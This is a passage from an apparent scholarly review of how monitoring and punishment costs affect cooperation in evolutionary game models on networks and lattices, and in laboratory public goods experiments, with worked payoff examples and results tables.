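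Cooperators can therefore withstand a monitoring cost only if they meet more cooperators than defectors do. Suppose a cooperator has a cooperating neighbours. A defector has k neighbours, of whom d cooperate, and all d are vigilant. If watching is free, the cooperator earns more when

a − d > (b − 1)d(1 − d/k).

Without vigilance, the right-hand side would be (b − 1)d. Vigilance therefore reduces the number of extra cooperating neighbours that a cooperator needs.

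For example, a cooperator with 16 neighbours, 12 of them cooperators, earns 12. A defector with 16 neighbours, 8 of them vigilant cooperators, has a temptation of 1 + (b − 1)/2 because half its neighbours are watching. It earns 8 times that, or 4 + 4b, so the cooperator earns more as long as b is below 2.0. If nobody watched, the defector would earn 8b, and the cooperator would earn more only if b were below 1.5.

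A monitoring cost reduces the cooperator's payoff of 12 by an amount that depends on how the cost works. The table gives the limit on b under several interpretations of the cost, assuming that the cooperator is vigilant.

| Monitoring cost | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Cooperator earns more if b is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 4 + 4b | 2.00 |
| 0.25 for each watcher | 11.75 | 4 + 4b | 1.94 |
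| 0.50 for each watcher | 11.50 | 4 + 4b | 1.88 |
| 0.75 for each watcher | 11.25 | 4 + 4b | 1.81 |
| 0.25 for each of a watcher's links | 8 | 4 + 4b | 1.00 |
| 0.25 for every agent | 11.75 | 3.75 + 4b | 2.00 |

A flat cost matters little to an agent with 16 neighbours because its income from 16 games is much larger than the cost. If every agent had 4 neighbours and the same shares of them cooperated, a flat cost of 0.25 would lower the limit from 2.0 to 1.75, compared with 1.94 for 16 neighbours. Pereda ran the cost simulations on a dense network, which may therefore make vigilance look more robust to a flat cost than it would be on a sparse one.

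The example also shows how vigilance can be worse than none. Suppose only w of the defector's 8 cooperating neighbours watch, and the cooperator pays a flat cost ε for watching its own neighbours. With the same payoffs, the limit on b is above 1.5, its value without vigilance, only if w is more than 4ε. Two watchers are enough when ε is 0.25, but at least four are needed when ε is 0.75. At that higher cost, with fewer than three watchers, the cooperator would be better off if nobody watched.

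### Who pays, and for what

Pereda writes that every agent bears the vigilance cost in each generation. Taken literally, with the same amount for everyone, this could not have affected the outcome, because agents copy one another according to the difference between their payoffs, and subtracting 0.25 from both leaves that difference unchanged. In the example at b = 1.5, the cooperator earns 12 and the defector 10, so the defector copies the cooperator with probability 2/24, or 8%, with or without the cost.

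Since the simulations did respond to the cost, it probably worked in some other way. Pereda's conference abstract on the same model, *On the emergence of cooperation under vigilance in networked societies*, describes a cost that individuals bear to become vigilant actors, which suggests that only watchers bear it. The finding that the cost lowered cooperation where vigilance was not universal also suggests this, because watchers and non-watchers coexist only there. The journal article does not settle who bears the cost, or whether it applies to each generation as a whole or to each link.

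If everyone paid for each link, the cost would cancel between agents with equally many neighbours, but agents on a scale-free network have very different numbers of neighbours. Suppose a cooperating hub has 100 neighbours, 60 of whom cooperate, and earns 60 before costs, while a neighbouring defector earns 7 from 10 links. At a cost of 0.25 per link, the hub earns 35 and the defector 4.5, so the defector would still copy the hub. At 0.75 per link, the hub loses 15 and the defector only 0.5, so the hub would copy the defector.

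Masuda simulated this kind of cost in a Prisoner's Dilemma without vigilance. The networks had 5,000 agents, with either exactly 8 neighbours each or 8 on average. When all agents had exactly 8 neighbours, the cost had no effect on cooperation. On scale-free networks, it began to erode the hubs' advantage at about 0.24 per link. At a cost of 0.3, scale-free networks had more cooperators than regular ones only up to a temptation of 1.4. At 0.6 the limit was 1.1, and at a cost of 1 the advantage was gone. These figures do not carry over directly to a model with vigilance, but they show that even a cost that everyone bears can undermine cooperation if it grows with the number of neighbours.

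*Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* compares a fixed cost of cooperating with one that grows with the number of neighbours. In its simulations on scale-free networks, cooperators did dramatically better when they split one fixed cost among all their neighbours than when they bore the cost again in every game. Monitoring costs can differ in a similar way. A villager who checks the whole forest on one walk has something like a fixed cost, while the cost to one who has to visit each neighbour's woodpile rises with her number of neighbours.

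### Watching as a contagion

In Pereda's model, vigilance spreads differently from cooperation. An agent copies a more successful neighbour's choice to cooperate or defect, but not its vigilance. An agent becomes vigilant only when enough of its neighbours are, regardless of the cost.

The simulations assume that agents cannot copy a decision not to watch, so second-order free riding cannot spread. A cooperator that does not watch still saves ε, but such cooperators cannot displace the monitors as they did in the one-shot theory. The cost of watching can affect only how well cooperators do against defectors. The simulations therefore show how much cooperation survives if a population keeps watching despite the cost, but not whether it would keep watching.

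By a rough estimate, if agents could also copy a neighbour's decision not to watch, watchers would fall from 99% of the population to 1% in about 900 generations, whereas Pereda's runs lasted 100,000. The estimate assumes that everyone cooperates and has 16 neighbours, that b is 1.5, and that watchers pay a flat cost of 0.25. A watcher would then copy a non-watcher with a probability of 0.25/24, or about 1%, each time it compared itself with one. On a scale-free network the decline might be slower, because differences in the number of neighbours affect payoffs far more than the cost does, and agents would mostly copy the hubs.

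Pereda tested two versions in which agents can stop watching, but watching has no cost in either, so cost never causes an agent to stop. In the first, an agent stops once the share of its neighbours who are vigilant is no longer above θ. Vigilance then promoted cooperation only at thresholds below 0.4. In the second, each vigilant agent has a 5% chance of stopping in each generation, and the results were similar. At a low threshold, an agent that stops will usually start again in the next generation, so about 95% of agents would be watching at any time. With b = 1.5, that keeps the temptation at about 1.03.

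### Separate networks for playing and watching

The agents that watch a player need not be the ones it plays with. Pereda therefore connected the same agents by two networks, or layers, one for the game and one for vigilance, which again had no cost. The vigilance layer determined the level of cooperation, while changing the game layer from random to scale-free, or from an average of 4 neighbours to 16, made no significant difference. This is a little surprising, because hubs help cooperation by playing many games, and the number of games they play depends on the game layer.

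A denser vigilance layer reduced cooperation, because an agent with many neighbours needs more of them to be vigilant to reach its threshold. At the start, a quarter of the agents are vigilant. With a threshold of 0.4, an agent with 4 neighbours needs at least two vigilant ones, which has a chance of about 26%. An agent with 16 neighbours needs at least seven, which has a chance of about 8%. The share of vigilant neighbours varies more in small neighbourhoods, so vigilance can more easily start in one place and spread.

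When both layers are scale-free, cooperation can also depend on whether the same agents are hubs in both. This made no significant difference when agents had an average of 4 neighbours in each layer. With an average of 16, matching the hubs as closely as possible gave full cooperation at every temptation tested when θ was 0.3 or less. Making the hubs of one layer the least connected agents of the other lowered the critical temptation at every threshold, and no threshold gave full cooperation above b = 1.8.

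Pereda and Muller found that two scale-free layers generated independently tend to have the same agents as hubs, because the usual method adds agents one at a time and the earliest ones tend to become hubs. The correlation between an agent's numbers of neighbours in the two layers was 0.68 at an average of 4 neighbours and 0.86 at 16. Shuffling the agents to remove this correlation usually reduced cooperation a little further, although the change was not statistically significant.

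### Other rules and other networks

Pereda and Vilone (2017), in *Social Pressure and Environmental Effects on Networks*, tested whether the benefits of vigilance depend on the details of the model. They left out the monitoring cost, arguing that it only makes cooperation break down at a lower temptation to defect. But their evidence came from one network and one imitation rule, with no second-order free riders, so it is weak support for ignoring the cost elsewhere.

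The strong results on scale-free networks, including the runs with a cost, depend on proportional imitation. When agents instead always copied their highest-earning neighbour, provided it earned more than they did, vigilance supported cooperation much better on random networks than on scale-free ones. Under this rule, cooperation was very low with separate scale-free layers for playing and watching, even at temptations close to 1. Pereda and Vilone conclude that hubs obstruct cooperation when copying involves no chance.

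Pereda and Vilone also mixed two kinds of copying. An agent copied a random neighbour with probability q, regardless of payoff, and otherwise copied the highest earner. At q = 0.3, vigilance had an effect only on random networks, and cooperation practically vanished once b reached about 1.2 or 1.3. At q = 0.5, vigilance had no effect on either kind of network.

Real people may not compare payoffs. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues found in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) that participants in a laboratory game responded to how many of their neighbours had cooperated, not to what those neighbours earned. If people behave this way, a monitoring cost would not make a watcher's neighbours less likely to cooperate, and would matter only if it led the watcher herself to stop.

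Pereda and Vilone then returned to proportional imitation and tried other networks. On a square grid, where each agent has four neighbours, vigilance could not sustain cooperation. Adding links between randomly chosen agents, 10% or 30% as many as the grid already had, raised cooperation above its level on a random network. They conclude that vigilance needs such shortcuts between distant agents to work.

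The initial number of vigilant agents mattered much less. On random and scale-free networks, it made almost no difference whether 5% or 45% of cooperators started out vigilant. On the grid, a single watcher often could not recruit anyone else, and cooperation then vanished at low temptations. Once a few agents had enough vigilant neighbours to join in, the starting number stopped mattering. A few watchers can rebuild vigilance this way only because agents ignore its cost when deciding whether to watch.

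When Pereda and Vilone allowed defectors to watch too, cooperation rose sharply. On scale-free networks, everyone cooperated at every temptation and threshold they tested. This is probably because defection no longer removes watchers. Once everyone watches, an agent earns 1 from each cooperating neighbour whatever its own strategy, so defecting brings no gain. Cooperators, meanwhile, raise the payoffs of their neighbours, who are often cooperators too. A flat monitoring cost would also do less harm in this version, since it would reduce the payoffs of defectors who watch as well.

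### Watching from further away

Pereda and Muller extended vigilance beyond direct neighbours, to the neighbours of neighbours and further. Vigilant agents at each step add to the pressure on an agent, with half the weight of those one step closer, up to a maximum that lowers the temptation to R. If b is 1.8 and 60% of agents at every distance are vigilant, the temptation is 1.32 when only direct neighbours count, 1.08 with two steps and 1 with three.

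On random networks with an average of 4 neighbours and θ = 0.3, cooperation collapsed at a temptation b of about 1.3 when vigilance reached only direct neighbours, about 1.7 when it reached two steps, and about 1.9 when it reached three. When it reached four steps, about 40% of agents still cooperated at b = 2. On random networks with an average of 16 neighbours, extending vigilance helped little, and cooperation collapsed by b = 1.4 however far vigilance reached.

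The improvement comes from the larger total pressure, not from distance itself. When Pereda and Muller averaged the vigilance at different distances instead of adding it up, a longer reach made almost no difference to cooperation. They justify adding it up with an experiment by Miranda and colleagues on 592 participants, in which contacts two steps away had about two thirds of the influence of direct contacts. But that experiment was about social influence in general, and it is not clear that the effects of watchers add up in the same way.

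Longer-range vigilance also helped only if agents played with those who watched them. On the sparse random networks, where the layers were unrelated, cooperation collapsed between about 1.3 and 1.5 however far vigilance reached.

Pereda and Muller repeated the simulations on real social networks of 34 to 110 doctors in four Illinois towns, using friendships for the game and advice for vigilance. With θ = 0.3 and vigilance limited to direct contacts, cooperation fell below 5% at temptations (b) between 1.4 and 1.7. When vigilance reached contacts up to four steps away, cooperation stayed above 5% up to b = 2 in every town. At b = 1.5, this wider reach raised the share of cooperators from 2% to 28% in Bloomington and from 10% to 40% in Galesburg, so most of the simulated doctors still defected.

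Vigilance has no cost in any of these runs, however many people an agent watches. On a random network with an average of 4 neighbours, a vigilant agent watches about 20 people (4 + 16) with a reach of two steps and about 84 (4 + 16 + 64) with a reach of three. At a cost of 0.01 per person watched, a reach of three steps would reduce an agent's payoff by about 0.8 per generation, a fifth of what it earns from four cooperating neighbours. Pereda and Muller suggest adding a cost of vigilance as a natural next step, because it would introduce the second-order free riders that the model leaves out.

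## Simulations of costly punishment and monitoring on lattices

Pereda's agents become vigilant regardless of the cost, so the choice not to be vigilant cannot spread by imitation. In another group of simulations, agents copy everything about a successful neighbour, including its choice not to contribute to enforcement. Second-order free riders can then spread as they do in the one-shot theory, except that each agent interacts only with its neighbours on a grid.

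### The public goods game on a grid

Each agent occupies one cell of a square lattice and forms a group of five with its four nearest neighbours. It therefore belongs to five overlapping groups, its own and one around each neighbour, and plays the public goods game in all of them with the same strategy. It then compares its total payoff with that of one neighbour and may copy that neighbour's strategy using the noisy rule described earlier, usually with K = 0.5.

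On a lattice, a defector competes with the neighbours it exploits. At r = 3.8, a contributor surrounded by contributors earns 2.8 in each of its five groups, or 14 in total. A lone defector earns 15.2, while each of its neighbours shares two groups with it and earns only 12.48. The defector therefore earns 2.72 more than its neighbours, whereas in a large well-mixed population it would earn only 1.2 more than its competitors.

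The advantage reverses along a straight front between a solid block of cooperators and a solid block of defectors. A cooperator there earns 8.68 and a defector 5.32, because most of the defector's partners contribute nothing. Blocks of cooperators can therefore survive in conditions where cooperators would die out in a well-mixed population, although defectors keep invading them. According to Helbing and colleagues, cooperators survive without any punishment when r is above 3.74 and eliminate defectors when it is above 5.49. In a large well-mixed population both thresholds are 5, so the lattice lets some cooperators survive at a lower r but requires a slightly higher r for full cooperation.

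Researchers usually present the results as a phase diagram, with the fine on the horizontal axis and the cost on the vertical axis. Each region is labeled with the strategies that survive there in the long run. Solid lines mark gradual changes, where a strategy's share shrinks to zero as the fine and cost approach the line, and dashed lines mark abrupt changes, where the shares jump.

### Peer punishers in clusters

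Helbing and colleagues started with equal numbers of defectors, plain cooperators and punishers who contribute. They divided the fine β and the punishment cost γ by 4, so β and γ are the most an agent can lose in one group.

At first defectors spread almost everywhere, leaving a few small islands of contributors. Inside an island there is nobody to punish, so punishers and plain cooperators earn the same, and chance soon leaves each island with only one of the two types. The two types then no longer compete directly, and each island grows or shrinks according to how its members do against the surrounding defectors. Punishers do better because their fines reduce the defectors' payoffs, and their islands expand until the plain cooperators have disappeared. In a well-mixed population, punishers cannot separate from plain cooperators in this way.

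At r = 3.8 and a cost of 0.1, punishers die out when the fine is small, leaving the mixture of defectors and plain cooperators that would exist without them. At a somewhat higher fine, punishers abruptly replace the plain cooperators. As the fine rises further, defectors gradually decline and disappear at 0.326. In a well-mixed population with this fine and cost, punishers would have to make up about 80% of agents to earn a higher payoff than defectors, but on the lattice a third is enough.

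If the cost is above about 0.65, defectors and punishers no longer coexist at any fine, and the population jumps from the punishment-free mixture to punishers only as the fine rises. This cost limit falls as r decreases, and eventually the region where defectors and punishers coexist vanishes. Punishers win at every cost if the fine is large enough.

A larger fine does not always help when the punishers are themselves defectors. Helbing and colleagues also simulated agents who do not contribute but do fine other defectors. At r = 3.8, these agents have no effect if punishing costs more than 0.095. Below that cost, they can form an alliance with plain cooperators, who provide the public good while the punishing defectors keep ordinary defectors away. The alliance needs the right proportions of cooperators and punishing defectors, and heavier fines upset this balance because punishing defectors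 also fine each other. At a cost of 0.01, ordinary defectors return once the fine passes 2.17. Above a fine of 3.88, the punishing defectors vanish, and the population behaves as if there were no fine.

### Paying before anyone defects

The islands protect punishers only because a punisher with nobody to fine earns as much as a plain cooperator. Pool punishment removes that equality because punishers pay even when there is nobody to fine. In the lattice model of Szolnoki and colleagues, a pool punisher pays a fee in each of its five groups, and this fee acts as a monitoring cost ε. A defector loses β in every group with at least one pool punisher, and plain cooperators are not fined.

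Inside an island, a plain cooperator now earns 5ε more than the pool punisher beside it. With a fee ε of 0.1, the punisher copies the cooperator with probability 73%, and the reverse happens with probability 27%. Even a fee of 0.01 gives plain cooperators a slight advantage, so they slowly take over any island the two share. Pool punishers last only where defectors eliminate the plain cooperators first. This often produces a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which defectors displace plain cooperators, who displace pool punishers, who displace defectors.

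At r = 3.8 and a fee of 0.05 or 0.1, pool punishers die out if the fine is small, leaving plain cooperators and defectors. At a higher fine, pool punishers abruptly replace the plain cooperators and coexist with defectors, and cooperation rises with the fine. At a still higher fine, plain cooperators return because the defectors that had excluded them are weaker, and all three strategies coexist. With a fee of 0.1, raising the fine further eliminates the pool punishers, leaving the same mixture of plain cooperators and defectors as without punishment.

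| Enforcers at r = 3.8 | When they pay | Cost above which they have no effect | Result of raising the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors who punish | For each defector in the group | None, if the fine is large enough | Defectors eventually disappear |
| Defectors who punish | For each defector in the group | 0.095 | Cooperation rises, then falls back |
| Pool punishers | In every group, always | Depends on the fine | Cooperation rises, then plain cooperators return |

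The costs in the table are on different scales. A peer punisher with a cost of 0.65 pays about 0.16 when it meets one defector and nothing when it meets none, whereas a pool punisher with a fee of 0.1 pays 0.1 in both cases.

At r = 2, where cooperators cannot survive alone, pool punishers can displace defectors if the fine is above a threshold that rises by about 1.25 for every unit of the fee. The slope is about 1.25 because, on a straight front, four of a defector's five groups contain a pool punisher, so the defector pays four fines while the pool punisher facing it pays five fees. In the well-mixed model, one extra unit of fine was enough to offset one unit of monitoring cost.

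A higher fee can also leave more pool punishers in the population. In the cycling region at r = 2, it makes punishment less effective, which helps defectors. They then reduce the number of plain cooperators, which displace pool punishers.

These simulations are easy to misread because the outcome can depend on the lattice's size and starting arrangement. At r = 2, with a fee of 0.1 and a fine of 0.79, pool punishers took over a lattice of 390 by 390 cells that began with a random arrangement. When Szolnoki and colleagues started the same lattice from large blocks of each strategy, it settled into the three-way cycle, which then invaded the population of pool punishers. From a random start, this correct result appears only on lattices more than 1,500 cells wide. A smaller simulation would wrongly show full cooperation surviving the monitoring cost. At r = 3.5 and a fee of 0.4, chance decides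 whether defectors or pool punishers take over within a range of fines ending at about 1.30.

### Funds for everyone, and rival punishers

In these models the fund protects only groups with a payer, which gives clusters of payers an advantage. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (Perc, 2012) removed this advantage by letting the fund fine every defector on the lattice. The fund also fines plain cooperators, at a fraction δ of the defectors' fine.

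With a fee of 1, payers abruptly replace plain cooperators once δβ exceeds 1. At δ = 0.5 and r = 4, a fine of 1.99 led to a mixture of defectors and plain cooperators, while a fine of 2.01 led to a mixture of defectors and payers. The same condition applies in a well-mixed population, where the fine for not monitoring has to exceed the monitoring cost. The lattice gives payers no extra advantage over plain cooperators, because a payer's fee benefits its neighbours no more than anyone else.

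Perc also compared the fees the fund collected with the cost of fining everyone who deserved a fine. The fees could cover this cost with up to half the lattice defecting, but never while any plain cooperators remained. Even without plain cooperators, the fees fell short when fines were small and synergy factors were low, because there were too many defectors.

When peer and pool punishers share a lattice, the outcome depends on how heavily the peers punish. In *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games*, Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó (2011) first had each peer punisher impose the full fine and bear the full cost for every defector, without dividing either by 4. At r = 2 and a cost of 0.8, solid blocks of peer punishers advance against defectors once the fine exceeds about 1.0. Peer punishers still die out at that fine, because plain cooperators, who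 avoid the heavy cost of punishing, spread along the front and defectors then break through them. Peer punishers need a fine of 1.48 to survive alongside defectors and plain cooperators, and 2.10 to eliminate them. Pool punishers die out at every fine.

Pool punishers could survive only when peer punishers' fines and costs were a quarter as large. In some of those cases, peer and pool punishers undermined each other, and the defectors won.

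### Conditional punishment

A punisher surrounded by defectors bears a high cost for little effect. Szolnoki and Perc (2013), in *Effectiveness of conditional punishment for the evolution of public cooperation*, therefore added conditional punishers, who scale both the fine and the cost to the number of punishers in the group. Suppose the full cost is 0.6 and a group has two punishers and three defectors. An ordinary punisher pays 0.45, while a conditional one pays 0.225 and imposes half the fine.

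At r = 3.8, conditional punishers need lower fines than ordinary punishers do to displace plain cooperators. Ordinary punishers win when the cost of punishing is low relative to the fine, but they cannot survive alongside conditional punishers if that cost is above about 0.56 (about 0.63 at r = 3.5). Once the fine is high enough to eliminate both defectors and plain cooperators, the two kinds of punisher earn the same payoff, and which one remains is random.

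Conditional punishers win partly by tolerating some defectors. Their territory develops narrow cracks filled with defectors, whereas ordinary punishers form solid blocks. A defector that spreads out from a crack soon runs short of contributors to exploit, so its neighbours stop copying it. Szolnoki and Perc also divided the level of cooperation by the average cost of maintaining it, and conditional punishment had the higher ratio unless the cost of punishing was very low. At low fines, conditional punishment is therefore better at keeping cooperation alive alongside defectors, but it does not produce full cooperation.

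In *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025), responsive punishers double both the fine and its cost in groups where at least half the members contribute. They compete with ordinary punishers on the same lattice. At r = 2.5 and a cost of 0.4, defectors collapse abruptly when the basic fine reaches 0.46. Across the costs tested, this rule eliminated defectors at a basic fine 10–20% lower than the opposite rule, under which punishers doubled both in groups of mostly defectors. Neither rule could sustain punishment when the cost of fining a single defector was above about 0.7.

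The saving applies only to the basic fine, so it is smaller than it looks. Responsive punishers charge and pay twice that amount in the groups where they do most of their punishing. Milder punishment can also win for another reason. In *Competition and cooperation among different punishing strategies*, Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2015) let punishers of differing severity compete and found that the mildest prevailed where cooperation did not strictly need punishment.

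Both conditional rules reduce what punishers spend on fines, but a conditional punisher has to know how many others in its group punish, and a responsive one how many contribute. The models provide this information at no cost. If it had a fixed cost, punishers would bear that cost even in groups without defectors, and plain cooperators would then displace conditional punishers from within, as they displace pool punishers.

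### Police on islands and punishment between groups

Kaiping and colleagues simulated peer punishers on a coarser structure than a lattice, with 20 islands of ten agents each. Agents mostly competed with others on their own island, but occasionally one replaced an agent on another island. Cooperation was highest when these replacements happened at a moderate rate. When they were too rare, defectors took over each island separately, and when they were too frequent, the islands merged into one population. Policing failed when its cost was high, but succeeded when its cost was low or it earned a bounty.

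Kaiping and colleagues also replaced the punishers with "monitors", who fine defectors and force them to contribute. This slightly reduced defection in a single well-mixed population but slightly increased it on the islands, probably because forced contributions also raise the payoffs of defectors, who then spread more easily to other islands. Monitors incur a cost only for the defectors they catch, so this cost behaves like γ, not ε.

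Taxing cooperators to support the police had similarly small effects. A compulsory tax helped a little. An optional tax usually did harm, because cooperators who did not pay it competed with those who did. It helped only when it was very high.

Who may punish whom also matters. In *Punishment in bipartite societies*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026) divide a large well-mixed population into two subsets, and cooperators fine only defectors from the other subset. If both subsets impose the same fine, full cooperation is stable when

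r > N[1 − (N − 1)βs],

where s is the smaller subset's share of the population. With groups of five, a fine of 0.4 and a smaller subset of 40%, r has to be above 1.8. The punishment cost is absent from this condition, as it was in the one-shot theory, but it raises the share of cooperators from which cooperation can spread. Adding a monitoring cost ε to the model would raise the limit on r by Nε, so a cost of 0.05 would lift it from 1.8 to 2.05.

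When fines are unequal, the stability of cooperation depends on the less well policed subset. If subset A imposes a fine of 0.4 and subset B a fine of 0.2, r has to exceed 2.6 when A is 30% of the population and 3.4 when A is 60%. The threshold is higher in the second case because most of the population can be fined only by the minority, B, whose fines are lower.

Feng and colleagues conclude that punishing across subsets can promote cooperation better than punishing everyone, at least when fines are weak. Part of this advantage comes from comparing the share of cooperators needed in one subset, which is at most half the population in their example, with the share needed in an undivided population. With r = 3, a fine of 0.4, a cost of 0.2 and two equal subsets, their formulas require 67% of the whole divided population to cooperate, against 50% if everyone can punish everyone. Their simulations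 of finite populations do show more cooperation in the divided population when the fine is small relative to the cost. Each act of punishment then hurts the punisher more than the defector, so punishing fewer people is an advantage.

### When reporters or corrupt officials pay

In two models that include monitoring explicitly, someone other than the enforcers bears its cost. He, Chen and Szolnoki (2018), in *Central governance based on monitoring and reporting solves the collective-risk social dilemma*, add an outside authority that monitors players on a lattice. Each member of a group draws up to 5 from a common stock. Cooperators put back 1, which is multiplied by the synergy factor, and defectors put back nothing. The authority detects defection with probability m. Cooperators can also report defectors, at a cost of 0.5 per group, and always do so when their own income is too low to cover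 their contributions. A defector is fined 1.6 with a probability equal to a weighted average of m and the reporting rate.

With r = 15 and all the weight on monitoring, defectors and cooperators coexisted at m = 0.739, but everyone eventually cooperated at m = 0.74. A rough calculation explains this threshold. Members of a well-stocked group all draw the same amount, so their payoffs differ only by the contribution, the reporting cost and the fine. Without a reporting cost, the expected fine of 1.6m would equal the contribution of 1 at m = 0.625. Cooperators with a steady income report half the time. If they report only in groups with defectors, reporting lowers their payoff in those groups by 0.25, which raises the threshold to 0.78. The simulated threshold falls between these two values, as expected if cooperators near defectors also belong to some groups without defectors.

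The authority therefore has to monitor more because reporting is costly. In this example the reporting cost is also wasted, because reports do not affect who is fined. He and colleagues found more generally that lower reporting costs and heavier fines raised cooperation. With r = 3, m = 0.48 was enough for full cooperation. Scarcity helped because cooperators kept reporting when their income was low but became less vigilant when it was high. The agents bear none of the cost of the outside authority's own monitoring, however intense it is, so there are no second-order free riders, and the model cannot show how much monitoring a population would be willing to pay for.

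Raising a cost has the opposite effect when rule-breakers bear it. In *Supervised tax compliance and evasion from a spatial evolutionary game perspective*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) use two lattices, one of citizens who pay or evade tax and one of regulators who each oversee five citizens. Fair regulators fine evaders, while corrupt ones instead take a bribe smaller than the fine. Both kinds earn a fee for each taxpayer they oversee, and both citizens and regulators copy more successful neighbours on their own lattice. Li and colleagues use "cost of monitoring" to mean the amount a corrupt regulator spends on avoiding exposure.

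In one series of runs, the fine was 1.2 and the bribe was 40% of the fine. When hiding was free, every regulator was corrupt, and Li and colleagues report that taxpayers appeared only at r = 2.65. As hiding became more expensive, taxpayers and fair regulators took over at lower values of r, where the temptation not to pay is stronger.

It is doubtful that compliance begins at the reported threshold of 2.65. If every regulator is corrupt, an evader pays 0.48 in each group and a taxpayer pays 1, so the game is the ordinary lattice game with a contribution of 0.52. Taxpayers should then survive from about r = 0.52 × 3.74 = 1.9 and eliminate evaders at about 0.52 × 5.49 = 2.9. These values are only approximate because the noise level differs (K = 0.1). Li and colleagues' map for the same fine and bribe also shows about half of citizens paying at r = 2 when hiding costs almost nothing. The reported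 threshold may be closer to the point where everyone pays. The lattices are also small, at 50 by 50 cells. The direction of the effect is more certain than the numbers because it follows directly from the regulators' payoffs.

With a bribe of 30% of the fine, raising the fine from 1.1 to 1.6 lowered the r at which taxpayers appeared from about 2.37 to 1.75. Higher fees for regulators also helped compliance. Raising the bribe first reduced compliance and then increased it, with the worst result at about 45% of a fine of 1.2. Small bribes do not cover a corrupt regulator's cost of hiding, and large ones deter evasion almost as well as the fine does.

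The cost of hiding has the opposite effect of a monitoring cost because it falls on corrupt regulators instead of fair ones. Corrupt regulators pay it every round, even when nobody in the group evades and there are no bribes to collect, so at full compliance they earn less than fair regulators by exactly that amount. In the model, inspecting costs fair regulators nothing. If it cost them ε a round and corrupt regulators did not inspect, fair regulators would earn more at full compliance only if ε was below the cost of hiding.

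## Laboratory experiments on the price of watching and punishing

In the lattice models, agents take up or drop enforcement by copying neighbours who earn more, whereas people in a laboratory decide for themselves whether to pay for it. In a typical experiment, a few strangers play the public goods game at computers for a fixed number of rounds, and the experimenter pays them what they earn. Many of them pay to watch or punish, although none would if they all cared only about money. Everyone knows which round is the last, and punishing in that round cannot change anyone's later behaviour, so nobody would pay to do it. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the first.

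Most experiments in which people buy information use the same stakes. Each token that a member of a group of four contributes returns 0.4 tokens to every member, so the synergy factor r is 1.6 and contributing a token costs the contributor 0.6. Leaving aside the money players start with, a lone defector earns twice what each member earns when all contribute. This is equivalent to b = 2.0 on the scale used earlier for groups of five.

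### Paying to see who contributed

Page, Putterman and Garcia (2008) believed that *Getting Punishment Right* reported the first public goods experiment with punishment in which information had a price. The 256 participants, all Brown University undergraduates, played 20 periods in fixed groups of four, with 10 experimental dollars each per period. In the baseline sessions, everyone saw every contribution for free and could pay 0.25 dollars to take a dollar from another member. In the costly-information sessions, participants had to pay 1 dollar to see individual contributions, and those who paid could then take up to 10 dollars from the others at no further cost. Two more versions kept these rules but made punishers pass each dollar they took to another member.

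Participants bought the information in 20.7% of periods but still contributed 8.33 dollars on average, compared with 7.09 in the baseline. The difference was not significant with 16 groups in each version, and the baseline sessions were held about five years before the others. The result is therefore weak evidence that charging for information helps, but it shows that people will pay for it often enough to keep contributions high.

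Those who bought the information were mostly the higher contributors. Participants were more likely to pay the further their own contribution was above the average of the others, and the lower that average was. This kept the information from the people most likely to misuse it. In the baseline, 62% of the punishments of a group's highest contributor came from the lowest contributor, and another 23% came from the second lowest. When low contributors had to pay for the information, they seldom did, and the number of such punishments fell from 95 to 33.

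In the baseline, each dollar taken from a group's highest contributor lowered that member's next contribution by about 0.18, while each dollar taken from the lowest contributor raised theirs by about 0.40. Free riding was profitable less often when information had a price. When one member of a pair contributed less than the other, the lower contributor ended the period with more money in 79% of cases in the baseline and 53% with costly information.

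But the design replaced the cost of punishing with a charge for information, so it does not isolate the cost of watching. A buyer who used the whole allowance paid 0.10 dollars for each dollar taken from a target, less than half the baseline price. Punishers took 6.11 dollars from a target on average, compared with 2.59 in the baseline. The published averages imply that participants spent about 0.21 dollars a period on information, compared with 0.28 on punishing in the baseline, but lost about 1.70 a period to punishment, compared with 1.11. Higher contributions added 0.74 dollars to each member's earnings, but the heavier punishment used up most of that gain, leaving earnings at 13.20 dollars a period instead of 12.88.

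The fee also differs from a villager's evening in the forest because participants could skip it in any period. They probably knew the group's total contribution before deciding, since they paid the fee more often when the others had contributed little. In a group that cooperated fully, they could stop paying it. A monitoring cost that people pay only when something looks wrong works much like a punishment cost.

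*Voluntary Contribution Mechanism with Costly Monitoring* describes a cleaner comparison, in which participants chose whose contributions to see and paid a fixed fee per person in some sessions and nothing in others. Making information harder to get lowered both contributions and average net earnings. As at Brown, the more cooperative participants were more likely to pay. Those who paid punished low contributors more heavily than those who looked for free, perhaps because a fee screens out the merely curious.

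### Paying for accuracy

In *Trigger-Happy or Precisionist?* (2019), Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni kept the price of punishing fixed and varied the price of accurate information. Their 240 participants in Hamburg played 20 periods in groups of four and could contribute up to 20 tokens per period. Without monitoring, a participant saw another member's true contribution half the time and a random number otherwise. Participants could buy up to two units of monitoring. Each unit raised the chance of seeing the true figure by 25 percentage points, so two units removed all error.

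A unit cost 0.2 tokens in half the sessions and 1 token in the other half. Participants bought units before anyone contributed, so the fee, like the monitoring cost ε, was due whether or not anyone defected. Purchases were either private or visible to the other members before they decided how much to contribute. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target.

The last column of the table shows what percentage of the possible gain from cooperation the groups realized. Zero means they earned no more than if nobody had contributed, watched or punished, and 100% means everyone contributed fully and nobody spent anything on enforcement.

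| Cost per unit | Purchases | Units bought (0 to 2) | Contribution (of 20) | Tokens spent on punishing | Gain realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Private | 1.04 | 14.73 | 1.01 | 39% |
| 0.2 | Public | 1.18 | 15.30 | 0.76 | 49% |
| 1 | Private | 0.62 | 12.72 | 1.50 | 9% |
| 1 | Public | 0.47 | 9.35 | 0.76 | 17% |

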